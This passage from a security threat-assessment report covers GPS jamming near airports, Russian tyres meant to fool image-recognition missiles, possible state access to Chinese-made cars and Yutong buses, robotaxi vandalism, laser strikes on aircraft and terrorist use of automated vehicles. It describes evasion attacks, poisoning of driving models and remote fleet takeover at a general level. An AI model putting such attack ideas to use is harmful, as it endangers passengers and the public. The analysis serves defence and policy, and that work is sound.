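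Collateral interference also happens in friendly airspace. On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received collision warnings about aircraft that did not exist, and some broke off their landings. A month earlier, an airliner and an army helicopter had collided there, killing 67 people. Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the warnings by testing anti-drone equipment. They had used a frequency close to one used by the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, although the aviation regulator had warned them about the risk.

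A false collision warning is arguably worse than a lost GPS signal, since it prompts the crew to climb or descend at once, possibly towards real traffic. Odd signals near an airport need not come from a military. Pranksters have broadcast signals for aircraft that didn't exist, and a driver with a cheap GPS jammer once disturbed a landing system at Newark airport. An explanation for the false warnings in Washington emerged within weeks because a regulator and a Senate committee could demand one. If the same warnings had appeared near Kaliningrad, many people would probably have called them an attack.

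Interference meant to protect an area can still be dangerous, and it may be a sign that someone there is about to shoot. On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS near Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian forces were defending the area against Ukrainian drones. Air-defence fire then damaged the plane, which crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. President Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that Russian missiles had exploded near the aircraft.

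### Why deterrence may fail

Suppose jamming reduces the chance that a drone raid will damage a refinery from 20% to 10%, and the damage would cost $500 million (both the probabilities and the cost are invented). Jamming is then worth $50 million per raid to the state that owns the refinery, whether or not an airliner is nearby. Fitting airliners with better receivers would not reduce that gain. To deter jamming, sanctions would have to cost the state more than $50 million per raid, and the state would have to believe that the sanctions would end if it stopped.

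By contrast, a state that jams to frighten passengers gains very little if every flight lands normally and the airline can explain what happened. The same receivers and ground beacons protect aircraft in both cases, but they discourage only the state that wants to affect the aircraft.

Judging by the record so far, condemnation seems unlikely to achieve much. RNTF's *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025) notes that ICAO has no real power to enforce its decisions and that earlier censure had not changed Russia's behaviour. North Korea was still jamming 13 years after the ICAO council's first decision. Ignoring censure does not prove that the two states are indifferent to the effects on aircraft, since a state that welcomed the disruption would ignore it too.

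In a threat model, frequent jamming near a conflict is best treated much like bad weather. An airline can expect it on certain routes, carry the equipment to fly without GPS and train crews to recognise false positions. Airports can keep the ground beacons that satellites seemed to have made unnecessary. Where governments are still talking, asking the jamming state to warn pilots or point its antenna away from an air route may achieve more than demanding that it stop, because it would give up less by agreeing.

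The comparison with weather is limited, because regular interference can hide a deliberate attack on a particular flight. Wijninga worries most about a coordinated attack that also cuts pilots off from air traffic control, which would remove one of the fallbacks that worked at Schiphol. A defender should therefore investigate interference that appears in a new place, switches from jamming to spoofing, or coincides with a radio failure, even if the usual interference seems harmless.

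### What would change with learned vision

An aircraft that navigated with a camera and a learned model would be much less exposed to this kind of interference. A GPS jammer doesn't affect a camera, and developers promote vision partly as a fallback for when satellite navigation is unavailable. To deceive the model, an attacker would have to put something misleading in front of the camera, such as lights arranged to resemble a runway. That would affect only aircraft close enough to see it, whereas a few transmitters can disturb the airspace of six countries.

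States could still cause collateral harm by trying to deceive each other's weapons. Russia has covered the wings of parked bombers with car tyres, and an American military official said in 2024 that this was meant to confuse missiles that identify their targets from images. In this report's terms, that is an evasion attack with a protective motive. A decoy runway painted to fool a missile might also attract a civilian drone, much as jamming meant for drones now disrupts airliners.

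Spoofing could also affect a vision system indirectly. After the learned detector finds a runway, the landing software needs to know which runway it is to calculate the aircraft's position. If the software uses GPS to look up the runway in a database, a false position could make it choose the wrong one, even if the detector worked correctly. Developers can test for this in a simulator by supplying a false GPS position with genuine pictures of the runway and checking whether the position calculated from the camera changes.

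## Assessing states that spy on, disable or deceive vehicles

Anyone with a suitable receiver can detect GPS jamming as it happens. A state that collects data from foreign cars, or keeps a way to switch them off, may leave no visible sign for years. Governments have therefore restricted Chinese cars because of what China could do with them, without publishing evidence that China has done so. Deception in war is easier to observe. Armies have an obvious reason to fool each other's machine vision, and some of their attempts appear in satellite photographs.

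### What a connected car records

In September 2026 Norway's Home Guard held its largest exercise of the year in Oslo, using cars the armed forces had rented from Hertz. Soldiers discovered that the cars had stored video of them. A lieutenant said the recordings showed who got in and out, where the cars went and how long they stayed (Balgaard and Rønning, 2026, *Kinesiskeide leiebiler filmet forsvarsøvelse*). Some also showed the codes soldiers used to open gates. The Home Guard kept using the cars because it had few alternatives.

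Hertz's business in Norway belongs, through Volvo Cars, to the Chinese group Geely. Volvo Cars denied that this was a security risk and said that nobody could share data with Geely without a legal basis. But at least two of the cars were Deepals, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese Cars Squeal On Norway's Military; Norway Yet To Confirm* (2026). Deepal is a brand of a different Chinese carmaker, Changan, so Volvo's assurance does not cover what Changan might be able to collect.

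The Home Guard could not rule out that someone else had received the dashcam recordings, but there is no evidence that the recordings left the cars. *Soldiers’ gate codes were captured by dashcams they forgot to switch off* (Udinmwen, 2026) treats the episode mainly as carelessness. It was a security problem even without a foreign spy, because the next person to rent the car might have been able to see the gate codes on its screen.

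Location logs can reveal nearly as much as video. In December 2024 *Der Spiegel* reported that a Volkswagen subsidiary had left data on about 800,000 electric cars exposed online, including precise positions for some 460,000 of them. An intelligence service could use such data to identify cars that park at a barracks every morning and trace them to their drivers' homes. Volkswagen is a German company, so the risk is not limited to cars from hostile countries.

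A security officer could check for some kinds of spying by measuring how much data a car sends. Video at 5 megabits per second uses 2.25 gigabytes an hour, which should stand out on a mobile connection. Sending a 50-byte position every ten seconds uses less than half a megabyte a day, which could easily go unnoticed among routine diagnostic messages. A low total would rule out continuous video but not tracking or the occasional photograph.

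### Bans at military gates

In 2021 China's military barred Teslas from some of its sites because of their cameras. Elon Musk replied that Tesla would be shut down if its cars spied on anyone. Several Western militaries now apply the Chinese military's reasoning to Chinese cars.

Poland's armed forces banned Chinese-made cars from secure sites in February 2026. According to AP's *Polish army bans Chinese vehicles from military premises* (2026), the restrictions also cover any other car that can record location, video or sound, unless those functions are off. Notes from Poland's *Poland bans Chinese cars from military bases* (2026) reports that military personnel also may not connect work phones to Chinese cars. The rules exempt the armed forces' own vehicles and publicly accessible places such as military hospitals and libraries, according to Help Net Security's *Poland restricts Chinese-made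 cars at protected military sites*.

Germany lets security officers at each military site decide whether to restrict cars. Its defence ministry says the policy applies to connected cars in general, but Potter's *Germany Restricts BYD, Nio And Geely Cars At Military Sites* cites a report that internal lists name particular Chinese models. Soldiers who own an affected car have to park outside and walk in. In October 2026 the US military barred cars made by BYD, the Chinese electric-car maker, from Kadena Air Base in Japan, without detailing its concerns. More than a dozen members of the European Parliament then asked the European Commission to assess whether BYD cars are a threat, according to AsiaOne's *EU lawmakers push for bloc to assess security threat from BYD cars* (2026).

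There is still no public proof that any of these cars sent military data to Beijing, as both Potter and Free Press Journal's *Chinese Electric Vehicles Pose Growing Espionage Threat To US Military Bases Overseas* acknowledge. The bans are weak evidence of spying, because making soldiers walk from a car park is such a minor inconvenience that it would be sensible even if the chance of spying were small.

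### The case for a remote-disabling threat

A connection that carries data out of a vehicle can usually carry commands in. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol and shipped it to Chechnya, where they found that somebody had locked it remotely. The machines already had the locking function for ordinary commercial reasons, so nobody had to hack them. A state that could remotely disable another country's buses and lorries at the start of a war might block roads and delay troops.

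The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security makes a detailed case for taking this threat seriously in its rule on connected cars, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). The rule covers the hardware and software that let a car communicate with the outside world, and the software for automated driving from level 3 upwards. It bans imports and sales if the supplier is under Chinese or Russian control or jurisdiction, starting with model year 2027 for software and 2030 for hardware. Carmakers under such control may not sell new connected cars in the United States even if the parts come from elsewhere.

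The Bureau argues that a company that supplies or updates a car's software may be able to read the car's data and change its behaviour. For instance, an altered driving system could open a door while the car is moving. Chinese law lets the authorities demand help from companies, and the authorities often forbid the company to disclose the demand. Companies must also report newly discovered security flaws to the authorities before fixing them, so the state has a collection of flaws that may still be unfixed. The Bureau cites Volt Typhoon as evidence of how China might use such access. This state-sponsored group hid in the networks of American infrastructure, where it could launch attacks later.

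Learned models add to the problem because a carmaker that buys a driving system probably doesn't know everything its developer trained it on, and can't look up the line of code behind a decision. A state that controlled the developer could poison the model without recruiting anyone at the carmaker.

The evidence for the legal powers and the hacking is fairly strong, but it includes no case of China disabling a car. In the Bureau's main example of a car hack, researchers disturbed the voltage of a car's processor, installed their own software and unlocked features such as faster acceleration and heated seats. That method requires physical access to the computer, so the example is weak evidence of what someone could do from another continent.

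One commenter on the draft called the threats hypothetical and argued that Chinese and Russian companies have good reason to avoid causing a conflict. The Bureau conceded that many of the risks are "forward-looking", but replied that the strategic benefit of an attack might outweigh the harm to the attacker.

The rule is narrower than the threat it describes. The Bureau initially considered six vehicle systems, including battery management, and kept two. It left out lidar despite acknowledging a risk, because a sensor's data has to leave the car through the communication system. It postponed buses and other commercial vehicles to a later rule. The rule also cannot recover data that manufacturers have already sent to China, some of it legitimately. An intelligence service may not need a hidden transmission if it can ask the manufacturer for its records.

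American politicians want to go further. Proposed legislation would add ownership thresholds that could affect carmakers based outside China, according to Yu (2026), in *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*. By contrast, new Chinese cars with driver assistance will have to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management, according to Kong (2026), in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*. Safety regulators have good reasons to want these functions, but spies and saboteurs would want them too, and manufacturers would have to remove or restrict them in exported cars to reassure foreign buyers.

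On 9 December 2026 the European Commission proposed banning access to connected cars from countries where it cannot rule out "malicious activities", according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Vernetzt Autoen* (2026). The proposal seems aimed more at who can connect to a car than at who built it. If the final law does the same, a Chinese car might remain on sale in Europe as long as nobody in China could connect to it.

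### The buses inside the mountain

Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses in 2025 to find out what their manufacturers could do remotely. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. The engineers worked inside a mountain, which isolated the buses from outside signals. They wanted to know whether the cameras could send pictures out and whether anyone could interfere with the buses from a distance.

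The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not transmit pictures. But Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could connect to its bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to update software and run diagnostics. The connection gave access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. It did not report that anyone had stopped the bus this way or that Yutong had tried.

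The Dutch bus could not receive software updates remotely, so the comparison doesn't show that Chinese buses are more exposed than European ones of the same age. A new European bus with remote updates might give its manufacturer similar access. The difference would then be which government could make demands of the manufacturer.

Some later accounts exaggerate the result. RSIS (2026), a policy institute in Singapore, wrote that Ruter had found the Yutong buses to be a national security risk, but Ruter's own account is more optimistic. The bus had only one outside connection, and its systems were not closely integrated, so Ruter could isolate it easily. Ruter also began delaying incoming signals to inspect updates before they reached the bus. It warned that this would become harder as buses gained more driver assistance and automation.

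Yutong rejected the central finding. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports the company's position that remote control is technically impossible, and that updates need the operator's explicit approval and affect only comfort, displays and diagnostics. Yutong also said it encrypts the data, stores it in Germany and uses it only for maintenance and improvements (Fortune, 2025). An independent laboratory could settle most of the disagreement by sending a test update through Yutong's own channel and checking whether the power controls accept it.

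### Separating access, intent and trade

The Chinese government's replies have mostly been about motive. When the United States published its draft rule in September 2024, China's foreign ministry accused it of stretching the concept of national security and discriminating against Chinese companies. In the dispute over TikTok, the ministry had said that China does not ask companies to collect data abroad in breach of local law, a claim foreign customers cannot check. The complaint about discrimination deserves an answer, because some of the countries restricting Chinese cars also have their own carmakers to protect.

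| Case | Demonstrated access | Inferred intent | Who gains from a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian rental cars | The cars stored video and gate codes | China might obtain the recordings | Rival carmakers |
| Yutong buses | The manufacturer can reach a bus remotely, though the two sides dispute how far | China might order it to stop the buses | European bus makers |
| Chinese technology in American cars | Suppliers can update software and collect data | China might use this access as it has used other networks | American carmakers and suppliers |

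The European Commission's plan clearly serves trade interests, combining vehicle security with reducing dependence on foreign trade, according to Journal du Net's *Avec Diversify EU, la Commission européenne veut protéger les voitures connectées* (2026). The United States imposed a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars before it finished its security rule. A government can have a commercial motive and still be right about the danger. One way to judge a restriction is to ask whether a Chinese company could satisfy it by giving up remote access. If not, the government should explain what danger would remain without that access.

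### Why a state would wait

A state could probably disable foreign vehicles only once before their owners cut the connection. Suppose that stopping a city's buses is worth 1 unit to the state in peacetime and 100 in a war. Each year there is a 3% chance of war. If there is no war, there is a 10% chance that the bus operator closes the connection. (All the figures are invented.) The value of waiting, *V*, is then

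*V* = 0.03 × 100 + 0.97 × 0.90 × *V*,

which gives *V* ≈ 24. Waiting is worth about 24 times as much as attacking now, even though there is only about a 24% chance that the state will ever use the access. In the other cases the operator closes the connection first.

If China stopped Oslo's buses in peacetime, Yutong could lose customers worldwide. In a war between China and Norway's allies, Yutong would probably lose many of those customers anyway. The risk of lost sales therefore deters China least in wartime, when access to the buses is most valuable, which also supports the Bureau's reply to the commenter.

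A lack of attacks is therefore very weak evidence about whether a state has access. Suppose a defender thinks there is a 50% chance that a criminal group has a working way to disable a fleet, and that a group with one would have a 60% chance of using it in any given year. After five years without an attack, the defender should lower the estimate to about 1%. If the suspect is a state that would attack only in a war, five peaceful years without an attack leave the estimate at 50%.

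But we would also see no attacks if a state had no access, or no wish to use it. So fear of a patient attacker can justify almost any restriction unless somebody looks for other evidence. Engineers can examine the vehicle, as Ruter did, and network operators can search for intruders who have not yet done any damage. Spying should also leave more evidence than waiting, because a spy has to use the access in peacetime. If cars were secretly sending large amounts of video to China, somebody would probably have noticed by now.

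### Tyres on bombers

In the autumn of 2023, satellite photographs showed tyres on Russian bombers at Engels, an air base that Ukrainian drones had attacked many times. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, explained in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft from above once it has tyres on its wings, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. Russia also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac, presumably to attract missiles.

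The motive is much clearer here than in any case involving a robotaxi. If a missile fails to recognise a bomber, Russia keeps an aircraft it would otherwise have lost. Unlike an attacker on a public road, the people protecting the bomber can cover the whole aircraft and leave the disguise in place for months, and they don't need to hide it from human observers.

It is less clear whether the tyres work. Moore gave no test results, and SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* points out that Russia has not explained them. The missiles that probably worried Russia may not have used learned models. Storm Shadow, a cruise missile that Britain gave to Ukraine, entered service in 2003 and compares an infrared image with stored pictures of its target. A disguise could confuse both this older kind of matching and a neural network, but fooling one would not prove that it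 fools the other.

The continued use of tyres doesn't show that they work either. If a load of old tyres costs $2,000 and a bomber is worth $100 million (invented figures again), even a one-in-50,000 chance of saving the aircraft is enough for the tyres to pay for themselves. A sensible commander might therefore use them while doubting that they work.

In June 2025, in an operation called Spider's Web, Ukraine attacked bombers at several Russian bases with small drones launched from lorries nearby. The tyres on the aircraft didn't protect them, but the attack is poor evidence of whether tyres can fool learned vision. Human pilots guided many of the drones by video, and a person can recognise a bomber with tyres on it. Ukraine's security service said AI could help the drones continue if they lost their signal, but it did not publish how well the AI coped with the tyres.

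Few publicly documented measures from 2025 and 2026 specifically target learned recognition. Armies on both sides have hung nets over roads and fitted cages to vehicles, but these physically stop a drone whether a person or a model is steering it. Armies would have good reason to keep a successful disguise secret, since publicity would help the enemy retrain its models.

Moore was most concerned about retraining as a weak point. If teaching a model about tyres takes six months and the other side can replace them with something else in a day, the model will nearly always be out of date. Decoys can become obsolete too. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anyone and that a decoy would have to imitate the normal pattern of activity around a real aircraft.

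### What a civil manufacturer should assume

A manufacturer should assume that a capable state could obtain its software, recruit an employee or get into a supplier, and then do nothing for years. Limiting what anyone could do with such access is more useful than trying to prove that none exists, which is probably hopeless. The manufacturer can design a bus to reject any remote command to cut its power while it is moving, and to keep running for several days without a connection. It can also send each update to 1% of the fleet first and let customers inspect it before it reaches the rest.

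These measures also help honest manufacturers reassure foreign customers. A company whose government can give it secret orders can't reassure them with a promise, because it might have to break the promise and deny having done so. It can instead give each customer the only key that authorises updates to that customer's vehicles. The customer then has to be competent enough to approve security fixes promptly, which a small bus company may not be.

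Robotaxi operators are less able to disconnect their cars. Waymo's cars regularly need help from remote staff, so without a connection some would soon be stuck waiting in the road. An operator can plan for the cars to stop safely and for staff to move them by hand, but it still couldn't run the service.

No manufacturer can inspect every chip that its suppliers' suppliers use, find out which of those suppliers a foreign intelligence service controls, or deter a government that has decided to go to war. Its own government may know more but keep the information secret. The manufacturer can still tell public authorities which functions someone could reach remotely and how long the vehicles would run without those functions. The authorities can then decide how many of a city's buses and ambulances should depend on the same connection.

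## Assessing vandals, protesters, pranksters and terrorists

Vandals, protesters and pranksters act for expression, attention or amusement, and terrorists usually want casualties and an audience. None of them needs a victim who will pay, so the financial calculations that rule out most criminal attacks on a learned model don't rule out theirs. Someone who throws an egg at a robotaxi wants an immediate result, whereas a state that can disable a fleet may wait years before doing so.

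MIT Technology Review's *Hackers Are the Real Obstacle for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2017) suggested that unemployed truckers, former Uber drivers and bored teenagers might dazzle autonomous vehicles, with the truckers using adversarial machine learning. It was roughly right about who would attack, but the people who have attacked robotaxis since then have mostly used eggs, traffic cones, knives and fire.

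### Eggs, cones and fires

Waymo began offering rides in Denver in September 2026. Police have since linked one man to about 30 egg attacks on its cars, according to *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf). He blocks a car with a Toyota Corolla and some traffic cones, then throws the eggs, sometimes without getting out. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the Corolla belongs to a company that supplies cars to Lyft drivers. The man may therefore be a driver who fears for his income, but this is a guess, since nobody has publicly identified him or reported a statement from him.

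Prosecutors said they did not believe he had committed a crime, because there was no damage. Waymo points to its cleaning costs, which Tangermann puts at about $2,000 in total, though Stumpf's "up to $2,000" could also mean the cost per car. If $2,000 covers all 30 attacks, each one cost about $67. If it is the maximum per car, the total could approach $60,000, and prosecutors might see the matter differently.

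In July 2026 Los Angeles police arrested a man whom a bystander had filmed on top of a Waymo, pulling devices off its roof. MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) gives no motive. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, describes an attack in San Francisco that May, when two people smashed a Waymo's windscreen while a passenger sat trapped inside for about ten minutes. On the Fourth of July, Waymos in the city stalled in heavy traffic and blocked several streets without being attacked.

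One attacker did state his motive. In January 2026 a man in San Francisco punched a Waymo's windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill the three passengers for giving money to a robot. According to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, the attack lasted around six minutes. It ended when bystanders cheering the man on distracted him enough for the car to get away.

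The most destructive attacks took place in June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids. People burned at least five Waymos, and the company withdrew its service from the city centre. heise's *Vandalism* quotes a spokesperson who assumed that the cars were there by chance. Some commentators suggested that protesters resented the cameras, because police can ask for the recordings. Different people in the same crowd may have had different reasons. A driverless car is also an easy target in any protest, because it has no driver to defend it.

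The motives behind the cone protests of 2023 are clearer because the organisers explained them. A San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars, which stopped the cars until somebody removed the cones. The group objected that robotaxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles, recorded everyone on the street and kept the city dependent on cars. Members of the public had similar complaints. One, quoted in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023), described a driverless car that went around a fire engine and parked in a bus stop. The protest drew attention, but California's regulators voted shortly afterwards to let both companies expand.

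In 2025 Riley Walz, a San Francisco programmer known for public stunts, got 50 people to order a Waymo to the same dead-end street at the same time. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same*, reports that the company disabled rides until the next morning. Walz says the shutdown applied only within two blocks, nobody got into the cars, and each car left after about ten minutes, with Waymo charging a $5 no-show fee. The prank cost the group about $250 and kept Waymo off a few streets for a night. Stern had listed both this prank and the traffic cones in *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle* years earlier, when Waymo's cars in Arizona still had backup drivers.

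### Counting attacks and attackers

A series of attacks on robotaxis may be less political than it looks. In 2024 San Francisco prosecutors charged one person with 17 counts of vandalism for slashing the tyres of Waymos over three days, according to OECD's *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism* (2024). The San Francisco Police Department says the same suspect also slashed the tyres of a rental car, the tow truck that came to collect it, and five occupied vehicles nearby. In August 2025 another man allegedly yelled incoherently and stamped on a Waymo's windscreen with a passenger inside, according to the San Francisco District Attorney. Improving the public image of robotaxis or lengthening sentences is unlikely to deter somebody in that state.

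Ride-hail drivers have the clearest economic reason to oppose robotaxis, and they mostly do so lawfully. Hoodline (2026) reports that Lyft and Uber drivers rallied outside the California regulator's headquarters in January, and that unions and drivers' organisations helped organise similar demonstrations in Seattle, Los Angeles and New York. These protesters are critics of the service, and listing them as attackers in a threat model would be unfair and useless.

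No public body appears to count attacks on robotaxis nationally. Waymo publishes its driverless miles by city, including 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67.1 million in Los Angeles through June 2026, but no matching count of attacks. Police in Chandler, Arizona, kept a count during the early tests, and Stern reports more than 20 incidents there, including thrown rocks, a punctured tyre and a pointed gun.

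Even a complete count of attacks would be hard to interpret, because one person can change it substantially. Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 50 million in the three months after the Denver launch, so the Denver man who threw eggs added about 0.6 attacks per million miles to the company-wide rate. If he moved away, Denver's count might fall sharply. An operator should count attackers as well as attacks, because one arrest can end a series by a single person but does little about a habit shared by hundreds.

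Waymo called the six-minute attack in January a "rare occurrence". Such attacks are probably rare per trip, although Waymo would have to publish their number to settle the question. The company carried out 15 million trips in 2025, so even 150 such attacks would have meant only one per 100,000 trips.

### A driver disguised as a seat

Researchers began studying this behaviour before most cities had driverless cars. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver in a car-seat costume and recorded how 67 people reacted to the car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. The driver could still see and steer, so the car was much safer than it looked.

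*Defense Against the Dark Cars* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2020) reviews five studies, carried out in three countries over four years, in which cars carried fake lidar and stickers that read "Driverless Vehicle". Interviews confirmed that most pedestrians believed the cars were driverless. The researchers saw ten cases of what they call griefing, a term from online games for harassing other players by using the game's rules or physics in ways the designers did not intend. They preferred it to "bullying" because some of the people were only playing.

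Pedestrians' behaviour towards the car ranged from playful to aggressive. According to The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public’s Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles*, some pedestrians in Mexico City nudged their friends towards it. People in the Netherlands were more inclined to keep away, and one called the car creepy.

The ten cases show that strangers will interfere with a driverless car for fun, but they are too few to estimate how often. The stickers also drew attention to the car, and some of the behaviour may have been curiosity about something new. Moore and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how long griefing would take to subside. It may take a long time, since people in San Francisco were still attacking robotaxis in 2026.

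Moore and colleagues also propose design principles, which they describe as speculative and meant to start a discussion. In general, they advise designing autonomous vehicles with griefing in mind. If the motive is amusement, for instance, a car should probably respond in the same dull way every time, because a car that honks, jerks or argues through a loudspeaker is more fun to annoy.

### How stopping gives a stranger power

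A robotaxi waits for a person or a cone in its path. This is right at any given moment, since waiting delays the trip by a few minutes and driving on could kill somebody. But people know the car will keep waiting, so a stranger can hold it in place for as long as they like.

A human driver usually stops too, but is less predictable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a prankster would pay $5 for the fun of blocking a car and $50,000 to avoid an injury. If an angry driver has a 1-in-1,000 chance of injuring the prankster, the expected cost is $50 and the prank isn't worth it. If the chance with a robotaxi is one in a million, the expected cost is five cents and the prank is worth it.

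An attacker who stops a robotaxi with a traffic cone, like a robber who blocks one, needs the model to recognise what is in the car's path, so a more accurate model would not prevent either attack. Programming the car to ignore suspicious cones would endanger road workers, and programming it to push past people would be worse. Impatient pedestrians also exploit the car's caution.

Remote staff do not solve the problem either. Waymo told the passengers in the January attack that it would not manually direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. This rule is defensible because a remote worker may see less than the car does, but it left three people near a man who said he wanted to kill them. Waymo could make an exception when the attacker is in front of the car and the space behind it is clear, but it would have to be confident that nobody was crouching there.

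In an online experiment, *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) tested an adaptive driving policy that punished human drivers for taking the right of way from a simulated automated car. The policy significantly reduced repeat offences. ("Stackelberg" refers to games in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds.) This approach makes sense for drivers who want to save time, because the car can ensure that bullying it delays them. It is unlikely to work on a griefer, who wants to cause delay and may enjoy the punishment.

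A faster human response seems more promising. In 2024 a woman whose robotaxi was being followed called 911, and the dispatcher said they could not send a police car to a moving vehicle, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2024). An operator could give the dispatcher the car's live position or reroute the car to a police station. The dead-end prank is easier to prevent, because the dispatch software can limit the number of cars it sends to a street to what the street can hold.

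### Laser strikes and hoax signals

Laser strikes on aircraft give a rough idea of how many people will interfere with a safety-critical system for no obvious gain. A cheap handheld laser can light up a cockpit from several kilometres away. The beam spreads with distance and scatters in the windscreen, so it can dazzle both pilots just before landing.

Pilots reported 13,304 laser strikes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, in 2023, and 12,840 in 2024. That is about 35 a day, or roughly one for every 1,300 flights the FAA handles. The number of offenders may differ from the number of reports, since one person can hit several aircraft in an evening and some pilots may not report a strike.

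Information about people who aim lasers at aircraft comes mainly from the few who get caught. In 2014 the FBI described two typical groups. Minors with no criminal record were usually curious or responding to peer pressure, while older men with criminal records didn't care about other people's safety. Smugglers also used lasers, for the practical purpose of hindering police aircraft. The Center for Investigative Reporting found 134 arrests and 80 convictions for 17,725 incidents between 2005 and 2013, or about one conviction for every 220 incidents. Federal law allows up to five years in prison, but that is unlikely to deter a teenager who has never heard of the law and will almost certainly not get caught.

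American pilots have reported more than 300 injuries from lasers since 2010, but investigators have not publicly attributed a crash to one. With no crashes in roughly 100,000 reported strikes, the chance of a crash per strike is probably below 1 in 30,000. Any single strike is therefore unlikely to cause a crash, but at 13,000 strikes a year, a risk just below that limit would still mean a crash every two or three years.

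If airliners start to land using cameras and learned runway detectors, the same people will also dazzle the cameras. They will not need to know about the detector or intend to attack it. Developers can test for this now by checking whether the detector signals that it has lost the runway or detects one in the glare with high confidence.

Hoax radio calls are rarer, perhaps because the caller needs an aviation radio and has to sound convincing. In 2016 Australian police charged a 19-year-old man over a series of false transmissions near Melbourne, one of which led an airliner's crew to break off a landing. In 2024 unknown callers tried to divert El Al flights over Somalia, but the crews became suspicious and checked on another frequency. The motive was unclear, and confusion between rival air traffic authorities in the region may be a better explanation than a hoax.

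Faking aircraft positions can be a form of graffiti. In January 2026 someone made a flight-tracking website show an aircraft with Air Force One's identity drawing a cartoon of Vice President Vance over Florida. A prankster can do this without a radio by uploading false positions over the internet, because these websites get data from volunteers that way. Pilots and controllers would see an aircraft faked by radio but not one faked by upload. An investigator should therefore first check whether any receiver other than the prankster's picked up the signal.

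### What automation would add for a terrorist

US officials warned early on that driverless cars could be used as weapons. In 2014 an internal FBI report described passengers shooting at pursuing police while the car drove itself, and cars full of explosives driving themselves to a target. Android Central's *Internal FBI report sees autonomous cars as rolling bombs* objected that such a car would obey traffic rules unless somebody modified its programming. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Future Environment Net Assessment Autonomous Vehicles* (OCIA, 2017) warned of attacks on several vehicles at once. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Black (2018) considered the technology in light of recent terrorist attacks in Nice, Berlin, London and New York, but saw opportunities for security as well as threats.

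No publicly known vehicle ramming has used an automated driving system. In *Update on Vehicle Rammings*, Jenkins and Butterworth (2025) count 324 rammings worldwide since 1964. The 27 attacks between November 2024 and July 2025 killed 76 people. Eight of the attacks were ideological, and reports mentioned mental health problems in eight. In New Orleans, a man who claimed allegiance to the Islamic State killed 14 people with a rented truck.

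An attacker who can drive would find a van more useful than a robotaxi for ramming a crowd. A robotaxi keeps to the speed limit, records its surroundings, has a link to remote staff, normally requires an account and, most importantly, stops for pedestrians. The attacker would have to make it drive fast towards people while continuously failing to detect everyone in its path. This is much harder than making a model misread one road sign. TechRadar's *FBI reckons driverless cars could be used … as driverless cars* reasonably asked whether the lack of a driver would make much difference.

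An autonomous vehicle could reduce the attacker's own risk. In Jenkins and Butterworth's data on vehicle rammings, 96 of 350 perpetrators (about 27%) died, and survivors can expect a long prison sentence. Jenkins and Butterworth compare this with airline hijackings, which rose from 28 in 1968 to 84 in 1969, when hijackers often went free and none died. In 1972 about 18% of hijackers died. American airports began screening every passenger in January 1973, and hijackings fell steeply. Jenkins and Butterworth suggest that the danger to the driver may be one reason why rammings have not multiplied similarly. If so, a vehicle that could attack without its owner aboard would remove a deterrent.

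The risk of dying deters only attackers who want to survive. Many attackers are in a mental health crisis or expect to die, and automation adds little for them. It would help people who want mass casualties, want to live, and have the skill to take over an automated vehicle. There are probably few such people, and they would have simpler options. One is remote control, which also keeps the attacker away from the target and needs no learned model. In 2016 Sky News broadcast footage of Islamic State technicians working on a remote-controlled car bomb.

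The better reason to worry is that an attacker who controlled an operator's network or its software updates might direct many cars at once, while one person can drive only one van. Even 1% of Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars would be 40 vehicles. Such an attack would take access that a capable state or a well-placed insider might have, and there is no public evidence that a terrorist group has come close to it. Past rammings are a poor guide to this risk, since large robotaxi fleets have existed for only a few years.

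Physical barriers help in either case, because a bollard stops a robotaxi as well as a rented truck. Butterworth says in the Mineta Transportation Institute's *Rising Vehicle Ramming Threats Pose Ongoing Continuing Risk, New Report Warns* (2025) that keeping vehicles away from crowds is effective, while checking who rents large vehicles can be difficult. Rammings occur in clusters, apparently because attackers copy each other. A fleet takeover would be harder to copy than a van attack if the operator could quickly find and fix the vulnerability the attacker used.

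### Planning for frequent nuisance and rare catastrophe

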